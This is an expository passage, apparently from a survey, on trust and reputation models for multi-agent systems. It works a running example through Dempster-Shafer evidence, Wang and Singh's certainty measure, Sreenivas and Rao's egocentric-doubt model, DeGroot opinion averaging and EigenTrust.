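Jøsang adapted the idea of unassigned weight from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which Dempster began in the 1960s and Shafer extended in a 1976 book. *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) applies the theory more directly to agents, to distinguish a bad reputation from no reputation. An agent gives each target three "masses", for "trustworthy", "not trustworthy" and "either", which add up to 1.

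The agent calculates the masses from the quality of the target's recent service, rated from 0 to 1. It looks at up to ten recent responses and sets an upper and a lower threshold, which are 0.5 and 0.1 in Yu and Singh's experiments. The share of responses at or above the upper threshold is the mass for "trustworthy", the share at or below the lower one is the mass for "not trustworthy", and the share in between is the mass for "either". If A rates good dealings 1 and bad ones 0, its masses for B are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

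This undecided mass therefore measures mediocre service rather than lack of evidence. After one excellent response from a stranger, an agent assigns a mass of 1 to "trustworthy" and has no uncertainty left, whereas in subjective logic its uncertainty would be 0.67.

To combine two witnesses, the agent multiplies each of the first witness's masses by each of the second's. Products in which the witnesses agree, or one of them is undecided, go to the conclusion they support. Products in which one says "trustworthy" and the other "not trustworthy" are the conflict. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

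combined mass for "trustworthy" = (*t*₁*t*₂ + *t*₁*e*₂ + *e*₁*t*₂) ÷ (1 − conflict)

conflict = *t*₁*n*₂ + *n*₁*t*₂

Here *t*, *n* and *e* are the masses for "trustworthy", "not trustworthy" and "either". In Yu and Singh's example, one witness assigns 0.8 to "trustworthy" and 0.2 to "either", and another assigns 0.9 and 0.1. The combined mass for "trustworthy" is 0.98, higher than each witness's own.

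Suppose instead that the second witness puts its 0.9 on "not trustworthy". The rule discards the conflict of 0.72 and rescales the remaining products, from 0.08 to 0.29 for "trustworthy", from 0.18 to 0.64 for "not trustworthy" and from 0.02 to 0.07 for "either". Although the witnesses contradict each other, the combined opinion has less undecided mass than either witness's own opinion.

*Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (Wang and Singh, 2007) repeats a well-known example against Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 79% chance of meningitis and a 20% chance of a brain tumour, and another gives a 79% chance of concussion and a 20% chance of a tumour. Each leaves the remaining 1% unassigned. The rule makes a tumour the most likely diagnosis, at about 0.73, although neither doctor thought it likely. This would make some sense if both doctors were completely reliable, since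 the tumour is the only diagnosis to which both give much weight. It makes much less sense if one of them may be wrong, as is usual with witnesses.

Dempster's rule also exaggerates agreement. If three witnesses each had seven good dealings out of ten with B, the rule would give "trustworthy" a combined mass of 0.93, whereas adding the counts gives 22 ÷ 32, or 0.69. The rule treats the reports as three separate pieces of evidence about whether B is trustworthy, so their agreement makes the case stronger. The beta models estimate how often B behaves well, and three records of 70% suggest a rate of about 70%.

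Yu and Singh let an agent consult witnesses only about targets it has never dealt with, on the grounds that trustworthiness may depend on who is dealing with whom. A has dealt with B four times, so it would ignore its friends' reports, however much they knew about B. It would use only its own masses and trust B if the difference between them, 0.5, reached its threshold. Agents may pass on only what they learned from their own dealings, which prevents the double counting that would occur if F1 repeated F2's opinion.

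### Few data and conflicting data

Agent A can be uncertain about agent B because it has too few observations of B, or because those observations conflict. Jøsang and colleagues call the lack of evidence vacuity and the conflict dissonance. More observations reduce vacuity but may not reduce dissonance. A partner that behaves well half the time stays unpredictable however long its record is. Asking friends or trying a small deal is therefore a good response to having too little evidence, but is unlikely to make an erratic partner predictable.

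The uncertainty in subjective logic depends only on the number of dealings, so it measures vacuity alone. Wang and Singh object that an agent with four dealings gets the same uncertainty whether all four went well or only two did. They propose a measure of certainty that depends on the shape of the beta curve:

certainty = ½ × area between the beta curve and the flat line at height 1

The flat line is the curve for no evidence. Any evidence raises the curve above the line in some places and lowers it in others by the same total area, so halving the sum of the two areas avoids counting the shift twice. Certainty is 0 with no dealings and approaches 1 as the curve becomes a narrow spike. For A's record it is 0.35. Wang and Singh multiply the certainty by the shares of good and bad dealings to get belief and disbelief, and the remainder is uncertainty. This gives A 0.26 belief, 0.09 disbelief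 and 0.65 uncertainty, compared with 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33 in subjective logic.

The table applies the measures to several records. The certainty for subjective logic is 1 minus the uncertainty, and the TRAVOS margin is 0.1.

| Record | Good, bad | Estimate | TRAVOS confidence | Certainty in subjective logic | Wang and Singh's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 4, 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
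| A | 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Hypothetical | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 7, 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| F2 | 6, 14 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| A, F1 and F2 | 16, 18 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Among the records with four dealings, Wang and Singh's certainty falls by almost half as the outcomes become more mixed, while the certainty in subjective logic stays the same. TRAVOS's confidence also falls, because it too depends on the width of the curve, but the designer must choose a margin.

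New evidence can lower Wang and Singh's certainty measure. If B behaves badly ten times, certainty rises to 0.72, and if B then behaves well ten times, certainty falls to 0.56. In subjective logic, uncertainty would shrink from 0.17 to 0.09 over the second ten dealings, even though B's behavior had changed.

A's certainty may be low because of few dealings, mixed ones or both, and the number alone doesn't show which. But Wang and Singh prove that the three weights together correspond to exactly one pair of counts, so an agent that receives an opinion can recover the evidence behind it. They find the counts with a numerical search because there is no known formula.

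Wang and Singh's certainty also mostly measures how well A knows B's average. An average near one half is harder to estimate than one near 0 or 1, so mixed records have lower certainty. Certainty still approaches 1 with enough dealings. For 500 good and 500 bad dealings it is about 0.91, while REGRET's reliability is zero. To treat an erratic partner differently from an unknown one, a model would need to use the estimate as well as the certainty.

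Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, show how the uncertainty measure affects discounting. In their example, an agent hears from two witnesses. One, in whom it has a belief of 0.2, reports eight good dealings out of ten. The other, in whom it has a belief of 0.9, reports one good dealing out of five. After discounting, the ten dealings count as 0.54 and the five as 3.9, so the less experienced witness largely decides the outcome.

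They also tested the method on the ratings of five sellers on Amazon's marketplace, predicting each rating from the earlier ones. For one seller, the average error on the 1-to-5 scale was 0.39 with their method, 0.47 with Amazon's plain average and 0.56 with Jøsang's method. The order was the same for all five sellers. But they used the belief weight as the prediction for both their method and Jøsang's. In subjective logic the predicted probability also includes a share of the uncertainty, so the test doesn't show how well Jøsang's actual estimate would have done. They note that marketplace ratings are mostly high, which puts any method that starts from one half at a disadvantage.

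None of these measures reflects whether the witnesses agree. In the table, A is more certain about B after adding its friends' counts than any of the three agents was alone, although F1 and F2 had very different experiences. The last row would be the same if the friends had agreed closely, with F1 reporting four good dealings out of ten and F2 nine out of twenty.

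## Weighting friends by agreement, and the doubt term

F1 and F2 disagree about B, but a pooled count of dealings doesn't show this. In *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents* (Sreenivas and Rao, 2019), the assessor gives its own opinion the most weight, and a friend's opinion gets less weight the further it is from the assessor's. This rule imitates egocentric bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on their own view. The assessor also keeps a number called doubt for each target. Doubt grows when the target behaves badly, and it makes the assessor consider opinions further from its own.

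The agents play the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Before each game, an agent estimates its partner's cooperation from its own record, its friends' records and its group's memory. It then uses this estimate as its own level of cooperation.

### From three opinions to one estimate

A's opinion of B is B's mean level of cooperation in A and B's most recent dealings, up to a fixed memory length. If a good dealing counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and the memory is long enough to cover all the dealings, the opinions in the running example are 0.75 for A, 0.70 for F1 and 0.30 for F2. Friends share their records of dealings, so A learns what F1 experienced but not what F1 heard from F2.

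A then gives each opinion a weight from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that peaks at A's own opinion:

weight = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π))

Here *d* is the distance between the friend's opinion and A's, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The spread of the curve, σ, depends on two numbers:

σ = (1 ÷ egocentricity) × doubt

Egocentricity is a fixed trait of the agent, and doubt starts at 1 for every target. Suppose A's egocentricity is 5, so that the spread is 0.2. F1's opinion is only 0.05 from A's, and its weight is 0.97 times the weight of A's own opinion. F2's is 0.45 away, and its weight is 0.08 times A's. The weighted mean is

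(0.75 + 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.30) ÷ (1 + 0.97 + 0.08) = 0.709

In the second step, A adds the group's view. The group memory holds the plain average of all members' opinions of B, which is 0.50. Each agent has an alignment between 0 and 1, which is the weight it gives the group's view. If A's alignment is 0.25, its estimate is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.709 = 0.657. From the same facts, FIRE's formula gave 0.59, and adding the friends' counts to A's own gave 0.47.

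F2's twenty dealings have almost no effect on the first step, because the weight depends only on distance, not on the amount of evidence. F2 has 4% of the weight there, which is 3% of the final estimate. But the group memory counts A and its friends a second time, and F2's fifth of that memory makes up another 5% of the estimate. Most of F2's influence on A therefore comes through the group memory, where A does not discount F2's opinion for disagreeing.

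The rule is also less egocentric than its name suggests, because it favours opinions near A's, whoever holds them. F1 gets nearly as much weight as A itself, and ten friends who shared A's opinion exactly would together outweigh A ten to one.

### Opinions that are too far away

Sreenivas and Rao designed the curve as an alternative to bounded confidence, a rule under which agents ignore distant opinions altogether. The best-known version comes from Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 paper, *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*. In each period, every agent takes the plain average of its own opinion and all others within a given distance of it.

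With a bound of 0.2, A would ignore F2 and average its own opinion with F1's, giving 0.725. With a bound of 0.45, F2's opinion of 0.30 would be just close enough to count, and the average would be 0.583. If F2's opinion were 0.29, A would ignore it and the average would return to 0.725. Sreenivas and Rao consider this cutoff too rigid. They also object that an opinion at the edge of the interval gets as much weight as the agent's own.

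*Bounded confidence model on growing populations* (2023) notes a related oddity. In a version where agents meet in pairs, an agent's opinion shifts most when the other opinion lies just inside the bound, and not at all when it lies on the bound. Several models replace the sharp edge with a gradual one. *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* weights other opinions with a Gaussian curve whose standard deviation is the agent's own uncertainty. This is close to Sreenivas and Rao's rule, but in their rule the spread changes with the target's behaviour.

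With a gradual edge, influence, which is weight times distance, still rises to a maximum and then falls as distance grows. *Emergence of polarization in a sigmoidal bounded-confidence model of opinion dynamics* (2022) finds this with a different smooth curve, and the same happens with the Gaussian. Without F2, A's result from the first step would be 0.725. F2's true opinion of 0.30 lowers it to 0.709, but an opinion of 0.50 would lower it to 0.683. A friend who wants to warn A against B can therefore lower A's result more with mild criticism than with severe criticism.

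Bounded confidence also has a different purpose, which is to describe how opinions change, so each average becomes the agent's new opinion. If A, F1 and F2 used a bound of 0.42, A and F2 would ignore each other at first, but both would listen to F1. After one step their opinions would be 0.725, 0.583 and 0.50, and after the next all three would agree on 0.603. According to *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026), earlier work has proved that any two final opinions are either equal or further apart than the bound. A wider bound does not always bring agents closer to consensus. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, writes that the 2002 analysis suggested smooth transitions as the bound increases, but that they are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic".

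In Sreenivas and Rao's model, friends' opinions affect how A treats B, but A's own opinion of B remains the average of its dealings with B, so A and F2 can disagree about B indefinitely. Other agents' views can affect that average only indirectly, if B responds to how A treats it.

### How doubt widens the curve

After each interaction, A compares B's level of cooperation with a satisfaction threshold of at least 0.5. A lowers its doubt about B by a constant *c* if the level was above the threshold and raises it by *c* if the level was below. Sreenivas and Rao base this on psychological research in which people respond to failure with self-doubt and to success with more confidence.

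The table shows how doubt affects A's estimate if the three opinions, the egocentricity of 5 and the alignment of 0.25 stay the same.

| Doubt | Spread | F2's share of the weight | After the friends | After the group memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | less than 0.1% | 0.727 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.709 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 21% | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 31% | 0.593 | 0.570 |

As doubt grows, the curve flattens and the result of the first step approaches the plain average of the three opinions, 0.583. If B really cooperates at 0.45, A's payoff rises from 1.85 with a doubt of 1 to 1.93 with a doubt of 2, because A holds back more.

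With A's actual record, doubt would be lower than 1. Every dealing changes doubt by the same amount, so it always equals 1 + *c* × (bad dealings − good dealings). After three good dealings and one bad one, it is 1 − 2*c*. If *c* is 0.1, doubt reaches 2 only when A has had ten more bad dealings with B than good ones, and by then A's own opinion of B would have fallen.

A's doubt depends on whether B behaved well, not on whether A predicted B's behaviour correctly. Suppose B has always defected against A, and A's opinion of B is 0. A's doubt still rises with every defection, even though A expected it. If both friends have an opinion of 0.70 of B, because B treats them better, A's estimate from the first step is 0.003 when doubt is 1 and 0.35 when doubt reaches 3. Since B always defects against A, A's payoff is 1 minus its own cooperation. A now gets 0.65 instead of 1 because its friends' opinions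 overrode its own correct prediction.

The opposite mistake is possible with a good partner. If A expects little from an agent that then cooperates fully, A's doubt falls even though its prediction was wrong, and it listens less to friends who had a better idea of that agent. After a long run of good dealings, doubt approaches 0 and A ignores its friends. If an agent built up a good record with A and then started to cheat, a friend's warning would have no effect in the first step until enough bad dealings had raised A's doubt again. Until then, the group memory would be the only outside opinion still affecting A. A rule based on the size of A's prediction error would avoid both mistakes, since doubt would rise only when A's opinion had turned out to be wrong.

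A has a single doubt about B and applies it equally to every friend, so it can't learn that F1's opinions are usually better than F2's. In *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (2023), each pair of agents has its own confidence bound, which widens when their opinions are close and narrows when they are far apart. An agent can therefore become more open to some agents than to others, but this depends on how closely they agree, not on how accurate either one is.

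### An omission in the printed equations

The weighted mean in the first step divides by the sum of the weights, but Sreenivas and Rao's printed equations and step-by-step algorithm do not. They only multiply each opinion by its weight and add up the results. The weights are heights of the bell curve, 1.99 for A, 1.93 for F1 and 0.16 for F2, so the sum is 2.9. That is far outside the scale from 0 to 1, and adding the group memory only lowers it to 2.3.

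The paper does not make clear whether the simulation program divided by the sum of the weights. Cooperation has to lie between 0 and 1, so the program must have divided, capped the result or corrected it in some other way. A weighted mean fits the rest of the paper, because Sreenivas and Rao explain that a flat curve gives all opinions roughly the same weight.

Without the division, doubt would lower A's cooperation whatever its friends thought, because the height of the curve is proportional to egocentricity divided by doubt. The undivided sum falls from 2.9 at a doubt of 1 to 1.6 at a doubt of 2 and 0.69 at a doubt of 5. Egocentricity would control how generous an agent is. For an agent with no friends and an opinion of 0.75, the sum would be 0.30 with an egocentricity of 1 and 2.99 with an egocentricity of 10. Each additional friend would also make an agent more generous.

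### What the simulations found

Sreenivas and Rao compared three types of agent. "Partisan" agents belong to a group, called a faction, and use the full model. "Individual trust-based" agents use only their own experience. They score each dealing 1 if the partner exceeded their threshold and 0 otherwise, and set their level of cooperation to the average of these scores. "Suspicious Tit-for-Tat" agents play Tit-for-Tat but defect the first time they meet a partner. The simulation pairs agents at random, and no agent can refuse to play.

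In the first run, Sreenivas and Rao divided 500 agents equally among the three types, with five groups, and varied egocentricity from 1 to 10. Payoffs were highest at a middling egocentricity, which they take as support for the conventional wisdom that neither overconfidence nor low self-confidence helps. But the average payoffs all lie between 47,050 and 47,400, a difference of less than 1%, and Sreenivas and Rao do not report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

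The running example shows why egocentricity might matter so little. Raising egocentricity across its whole range, from 1 to 10, increases A's estimate after the first step only from 0.593 to 0.727. The group memory reduces the difference further.

Group members did better than individual trust-based agents and suspicious Tit-for-Tat agents in populations from 50 to 500 agents. In a run with up to 20,000 interactions, group members earned about 1.9 per dealing, compared with 1.7 for individual trust-based agents and 1.35 for suspicious Tit-for-Tat agents. Two agents that always cooperate halfway would each earn 2.25, so even the group members were far from full cooperation.

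The suspicious Tit-for-Tat agents are a weak comparison. About a third of their dealings are with their own type, and in these both agents earn 1 every time, because each starts by defecting and then copies the other. The individual trust-based agents, unlike the group members, have no friends, group memory or doubt, and they reduce each dealing to success or failure. An agent with a threshold of 0.7 therefore counts a partner that always cooperates at 0.6 as a complete failure. With so many differences between the individual agents and the group members, the gap of 0.2 between them doesn't show that listening to friends helps.

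Agents in larger groups earned slightly higher payoffs. In a population of 1,300, half the agents belonged to groups of 10 to 225 members, and average payoffs ranged from about 129,000 to 138,000, so a group more than twenty times as large earned at most 7% more per member. Sreenivas and Rao compare this with Sarnoff's Law, a rule of thumb that the value of a broadcast network grows in proportion to its audience, but they acknowledge a "large offset", which accounts for nearly all of the payoff.

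### Friends who always cooperate

Part of this increase may come from cooperation between friends rather than from information. In the model, friends always cooperate fully with each other, so both earn 3 whenever they meet. A group of *z* members can have at most *z*²/8 friendships, an average of *z*/4 friends each. At that limit, a member of a group of 225 has about 56 friends (4.3% of the population), while a member of a group of 10 has two or three (0.2%). If agents earn about 1.9 per meeting with non-friends, the extra meetings with friends raise the larger group's payoff by about 2.4%, or a third of the increase.

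The rule can also raise payoffs indirectly, because each friend's record of full cooperation enters the group memory. In a group at the limit, about a quarter of the members have an opinion of 1 about any given member. Members who are not its friends then see a higher group average for it, cooperate more with it and get more back. In the group of 225, 17% of a member's dealings are with other members, so this could account for much of the remaining increase.

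Friendship explains less of the difference between types. If the run that compared payoffs per dealing also had five groups, each group had about 33 members, and a member would meet a friend in at most about 1.7% of its dealings. These meetings would add roughly 0.02 to its average payoff, a tenth of its lead over the individual trust-based agents. Even full cooperation with the rest of its group would add less than 0.08.

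No run removes the rule that friends cooperate fully while keeping the rest of the model. The closest is a run with 200 agents, a third of them group members, in which the number of groups rose from 10 to 100. With 100 groups and about 67 members, most groups had one member or none. A lone member has no friends, and its group memory contains only its own opinions. Payoffs fell as the number of groups grew, as Sreenivas and Rao expected, but they stayed between 19,900 and 20,600. This difference of at most 3.5% is the combined value of friends' opinions, the group memory and friends' cooperation in groups that averaged at most about seven members.

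Sreenivas and Rao give no values for the memory length, the satisfaction threshold, the alignment or the step by which doubt changes, so it is also hard to repeat the experiments or test whether the results depend on particular settings.

### When agreement is a sign of good advice

Giving more weight to those who agree with you looks like a bias, but it can be reasonable when there is no other way to judge advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, start from a simple calculation. Suppose a judge and an adviser each choose one of two answers independently. If the judge is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

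probability of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the judge is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with it on 62% of questions, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time agrees with it on 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, so the judge can tell the two apart without learning the correct answers. This works only if the judge does better than chance. If the judge is right half of the time, every adviser agrees with it half of the time.

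Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people also use their own confidence to judge advisers. If they are sure of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong and should lose a lot of trust. If they are guessing, disagreement is much weaker evidence against the adviser.

In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes, shown for less than a fifth of a second, contained more dots. The difficulty was adjusted so that each person was right about 70% of the time. After each answer, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. The accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, with no reliable difference between the groups. Participants without feedback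 rated the accurate advisers higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The advisers in that experiment were independent of the participant. In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, like someone who shares the participant's errors. It supported 79% of the participant's correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was, if anything, a sign that the participant was wrong. Without feedback, participants rated advisers higher the more often they agreed. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far participants changed their answers. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most, but agreement still raised them.

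A third experiment compared three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall. One agreed more often when the participant was confident, one when the participant was unsure, and one equally often in both cases. Without feedback, participants gave the highest rating to the adviser who agreed more when they were confident, although the difference was statistically reliable only in comparison with the adviser whose agreement did not depend on confidence. With feedback, they gave the highest rating to the adviser who agreed more when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

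These results only partly justify Sreenivas and Rao's weights. Their agents get feedback, because each dealing with B shows how well each friend's opinion predicted it. They ignore this feedback, whereas TRAVOS uses such information to discount inaccurate witnesses. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants also formed a view of each adviser over many questions, and advisers who usually agreed with a participant kept more influence even when they disagreed. In Sreenivas and Rao's model, F2 loses weight for disagreeing with A about B, however often the two agree about other agents.

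A better argument for the weights is that B may treat different agents differently. The question about the dots had one right answer for everyone, but F1 and F2 may both be right about how B treats them. A needs to know which friend's position is more like its own, and A's record with B is evidence of that. Three good dealings and one bad one are 5.4 times as likely if B treats A as it treats F1, with a 70% chance of a good dealing, as they are if B treats A as it treats F2. With a spread of 0.2, F1 gets about 12 times F2's weight, so the curve favors F1, as it should, but too strongly.

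The error is much larger when A knows less. Suppose A has had one dealing with B, and it was good, so A's opinion of B is 1. That outcome is only 2.3 times as likely if B treats A like F1 as it is if B treats A like F2, but F1 would get 148 times F2's weight. After 40 dealings, 30 of them good, A's record would be more than ten million times as likely if B treats A like F1, but F1 would get only 12 times F2's weight at the same doubt. The gap between the weights changes with how satisfied A is, when it should change with how much A has seen. The beta models track how scarce the evidence is, but they don't use this to compare friends in this way.

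Agreement is also less informative if the friends' records are not independent. Sreenivas and Rao's agents share only their own dealings, which helps keep the records independent, but the group memory still affects how every member treats B. If B copies its partner's last move, as the suspicious Tit-for-Tat agents do, a low opinion in the group memory can lead several members to cooperate less with B and receive less cooperation in return. Their records then agree partly because the members started with a shared opinion.

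Pescetelli and Yeung simulated many agents judging one another by agreement. Each agent repeatedly guessed which of two events had occurred. Half expected one event and half the other, and both halves were equally accurate. When feedback was rare and the evidence was weak, agents came to trust those who shared their bias more than those who did not. Halfway through another simulation, agents began to adjust their biases to what they learned. The biases soon faded if agents chose advisers at random or often got feedback. If feedback was scarce and agents chose advisers they already trusted, the biases lasted, because like-minded agents kept confirming one another's expectations. Sreenivas and Rao's simulations do not test whether biases persist this way, because friendships form at random and never change, so agents cannot seek out friends who agree with them.

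## Group memories and opinions averaged across a network

In Sreenivas and Rao's model, the members of a group share one group memory. Members can also reach a common opinion without a shared memory if each repeatedly averages its opinion with those of its neighbours. Either method can give some members' evidence more weight than it should have.

### What a shared store counts

A store can hold members' dealings or their opinions. For B, a store of dealings gives 0.45 and a store of opinions gives 0.50. Sreenivas and Rao use a store of opinions, which they call an "unbiased aggregate" of the members' views. But a single dealing changes the average opinion more if it comes from a member with few other dealings. One more bad dealing with B would lower the average by 0.033 if G1 had it, but by only 0.003 if F2 had it. In a store of dealings, it would lower the figure by 0.011 in both cases.

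Pooling the dealings works best if B treats every member alike. If it doesn't, the average of 0.50 is a better guide to how B treats a typical member, because half of the pooled dealings are F2's. A store that keeps each member's counts can produce either figure, but one that keeps only the average can't produce the pooled figure.

When group members also consult each other, they count some opinions twice. Sreenivas and Rao's model double-counts A's own opinion and those of A's friends. The table shows each member's weight in A's estimate of B when egocentricity is 5, doubt is 1 and alignment is 0.25.

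| Agent | Share of the dealings | Weight before the group memory | Weight through the group memory | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.366 | 0.05 | 0.416 |
| F1 | 25% | 0.355 | 0.05 | 0.405 |
| F2 | 50% | 0.029 | 0.05 | 0.079 |
| G1 | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| G2 | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A and F1 had 35% of the dealings and get 82% of the weight. F2 had half of the dealings and gets 8%.

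A could remove the duplicates if it knew how many members had contributed. Five opinions that average 0.50 add up to 2.5. A's own opinion and its friends' add up to 1.75, which leaves 0.75 for G1 and G2, an average of 0.375. If A uses this figure in place of 0.50, its estimate falls from 0.657 to 0.625. A then counts each opinion once, but F2's weight falls to 0.029, so A ignores almost everything F2 has seen. The double counting had partly made up for the low weight A gives to friends who disagree with it.

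In Sreenivas and Rao's model, members contribute only opinions based on their own dealings. If they also moved their opinions a quarter of the way toward the store's 0.50 in every round and wrote the changed opinions back, the store would stay at 0.50 and their opinions would converge on it. After ten rounds, A's opinion would be 0.51 and F2's 0.49. The members would then seem to agree about B, and their opinions would no longer show that F1 and F2 had very different experiences.

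### Averaging with neighbours

The same thing can happen without a store. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study a rule that goes back largely to the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it listens to, which may include its own:

new opinion of agent *i* = sum over all agents *j* of (weight *i* gives *j* × old opinion of *j*)

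Each agent's weights add up to 1 and never change. Suppose A and F2 each talk only with F1, and all three give equal weight to every opinion they have, including their own. A and F2 then each average two opinions, and F1 averages three.

| Round | A | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.600 | 0.572 |
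| 5 | 0.607 | 0.600 | 0.593 |

The three opinions converge to 0.60. Golub and Jackson explain that agents usually reach a consensus because the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks. It shrinks because at least one agent with the lowest opinion must listen to an agent with a higher one, and at least one with the highest must listen to an agent with a lower one.

This requires a chain of listening from every agent to every other. If A and F1 listened only to each other and F2 to nobody else, A and F1 would settle at 0.725 and F2 would stay at 0.30. Opinions can also fail to settle when no agent counts its own. Suppose A and F2 copied F1 while F1 averaged A and F2. After one round, F1 would be at 0.525 and the others at 0.70. After the next, F1 would be at 0.70 and the others at 0.525, and they would keep swapping forever. If even one of them gave some weight to its own opinion,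 the swapping would die out.

### Why well-connected agents count for more

The consensus of 0.60 is a weighted average of the original opinions, with weights of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for F1 and 2/7 for F2. When ties run both ways and agents give equal weight to every opinion they average, an agent's influence is proportional to how many opinions it averages. F1 has the most influence because it is in the middle and averages three opinions, including its own, while A and F2 average two each.

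F1 has heard all three opinions after the first round, so the second round gives it no new information. By then, half of A's opinion and half of F2's come from F1. F1 still averages both opinions in as if they were new, which raises the weight of its original opinion in its current one from 1/3 to 4/9. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. They show that it makes an agent's influence depend on its connections as well as its accuracy.

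If F2 were in the middle instead of F1, the consensus would be 0.543, and with A in the middle it would be 0.607, even though the evidence is the same in all three cases. Pooling the three agents' dealings gives 0.47. None of the arrangements comes close to that, because DeGroot's rule doesn't account for the number of dealings unless the weights reflect it. Even well-chosen weights rarely solve the problem. According to Golub and Jackson, DeMarzo and colleagues found that a fixed-size group's consensus makes the best use of its members' information only if the weights meet a "knife-edge restriction".

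Golub and Jackson instead study growing groups in which each agent starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of the same quantity. They prove that the consensus approaches the true value if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks toward zero. This happens if everyone talks to everyone, but not if one agent talks to all the others and they talk only to it. In that second network, with *n* agents, the central agent averages *n* opinions, including its own, and the others average two each, so the central agent's influence is *n* ÷ (3*n* − 2). That is 38% for five agents and still 33% for a thousand, so adding members hardly reduces the effect of the central agent's error about B on the consensus.

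This result also assumes there is one true value. If B treats F1 and F2 differently, repeated averaging replaces two accurate opinions with a figure that is wrong for both.

### EigenTrust

In DeGroot's model the weights are given. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, derive them from experience. Their setting is a file-sharing network whose members, called peers, download files from each other, and some peers supply fake files. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from another peer from its good ones, and turns the results into shares:

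trust of *i* in *j* = max(good − bad, 0) ÷ sum of these values over all the peers that *i* has rated

The difference for B is 2 in A's records, 4 in F1's, −8 in F2's, 0 in G1's and −2 in G2's. Negative differences are set to zero, so F2's fourteen bad dealings with B count the same as no dealings at all. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and also note that the shares are only relative. If B were the only agent with which A had a positive record, A's trust in B would be 1, even though one dealing in four went badly.

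To learn about a peer it doesn't know, A asks the peers it has dealt with and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it. A can then ask their acquaintances in the same way, and so on. If this continues for long enough, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, regardless of where it started. Each peer's score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the peers that give it. This list is the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

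A peer's EigenTrust score is its influence weight in DeGroot's model, which is the influence its opinion would have if all peers listened to each other in proportion to their trust. DeMarzo and colleagues treat this influence as a bias, but in EigenTrust it is the intended result, because a peer should score highly if highly trusted peers trust it. This design relies on Kamvar and colleagues' assumption that peers who supply authentic files are also likely to report honestly on others.

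The scores need a correction to be sure of settling. Some peers may trust nobody, and a closed group of peers may trust only each other. The designers therefore choose a few peers that they know to be reliable, and every peer gives them a fixed share of its trust:

new scores = (1 − *a*) × trust-weighted sums + *a* × scores of the pre-trusted peers

This links every peer to the pre-trusted ones and guarantees convergence. It also makes the result depend on which peers the designers choose to pre-trust, a choice Kamvar and colleagues call essential to the algorithm.

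In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, 63 good peers, including three pre-trusted ones, shared a network with malicious peers that acted independently and made up as much as 70% of the total. When peers used the scores to choose their sources, about 10% of downloads were fake or faulty. The researchers attribute most of these to good peers that occasionally uploaded a bad file by mistake, for example because they had not deleted a fake one they had downloaded. Even without malicious peers, the rate was 5%.

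When peers share the same scores, they can also all choose the same partner. In a test with 20 good peers that always downloaded from the peer with the highest score, one peer ended up supplying nearly as much as it could. It was a different peer in each run, probably because of an early lead rather than better service. Kamvar and colleagues instead let peers choose at random in proportion to the scores, with a 10% chance of trying a peer whose score is zero. The busiest peer then handled 8% of downloads. Choosing in proportion also suits scores that always add up to 1, because the average score falls as the network grows and is only 0.001 with 1,000 peers. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) describes selection in EigenTrust as a threshold rule, where a peer deals only with those above a minimum score, but that minimum would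 have to fall as the network grew.

Every peer sees the same score for B, however B has treated it. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer could use a weighted mean of this common score and its own trust values, so that it can avoid a partner that treats it badly but treats everyone else well.

### Gossip over a changing network

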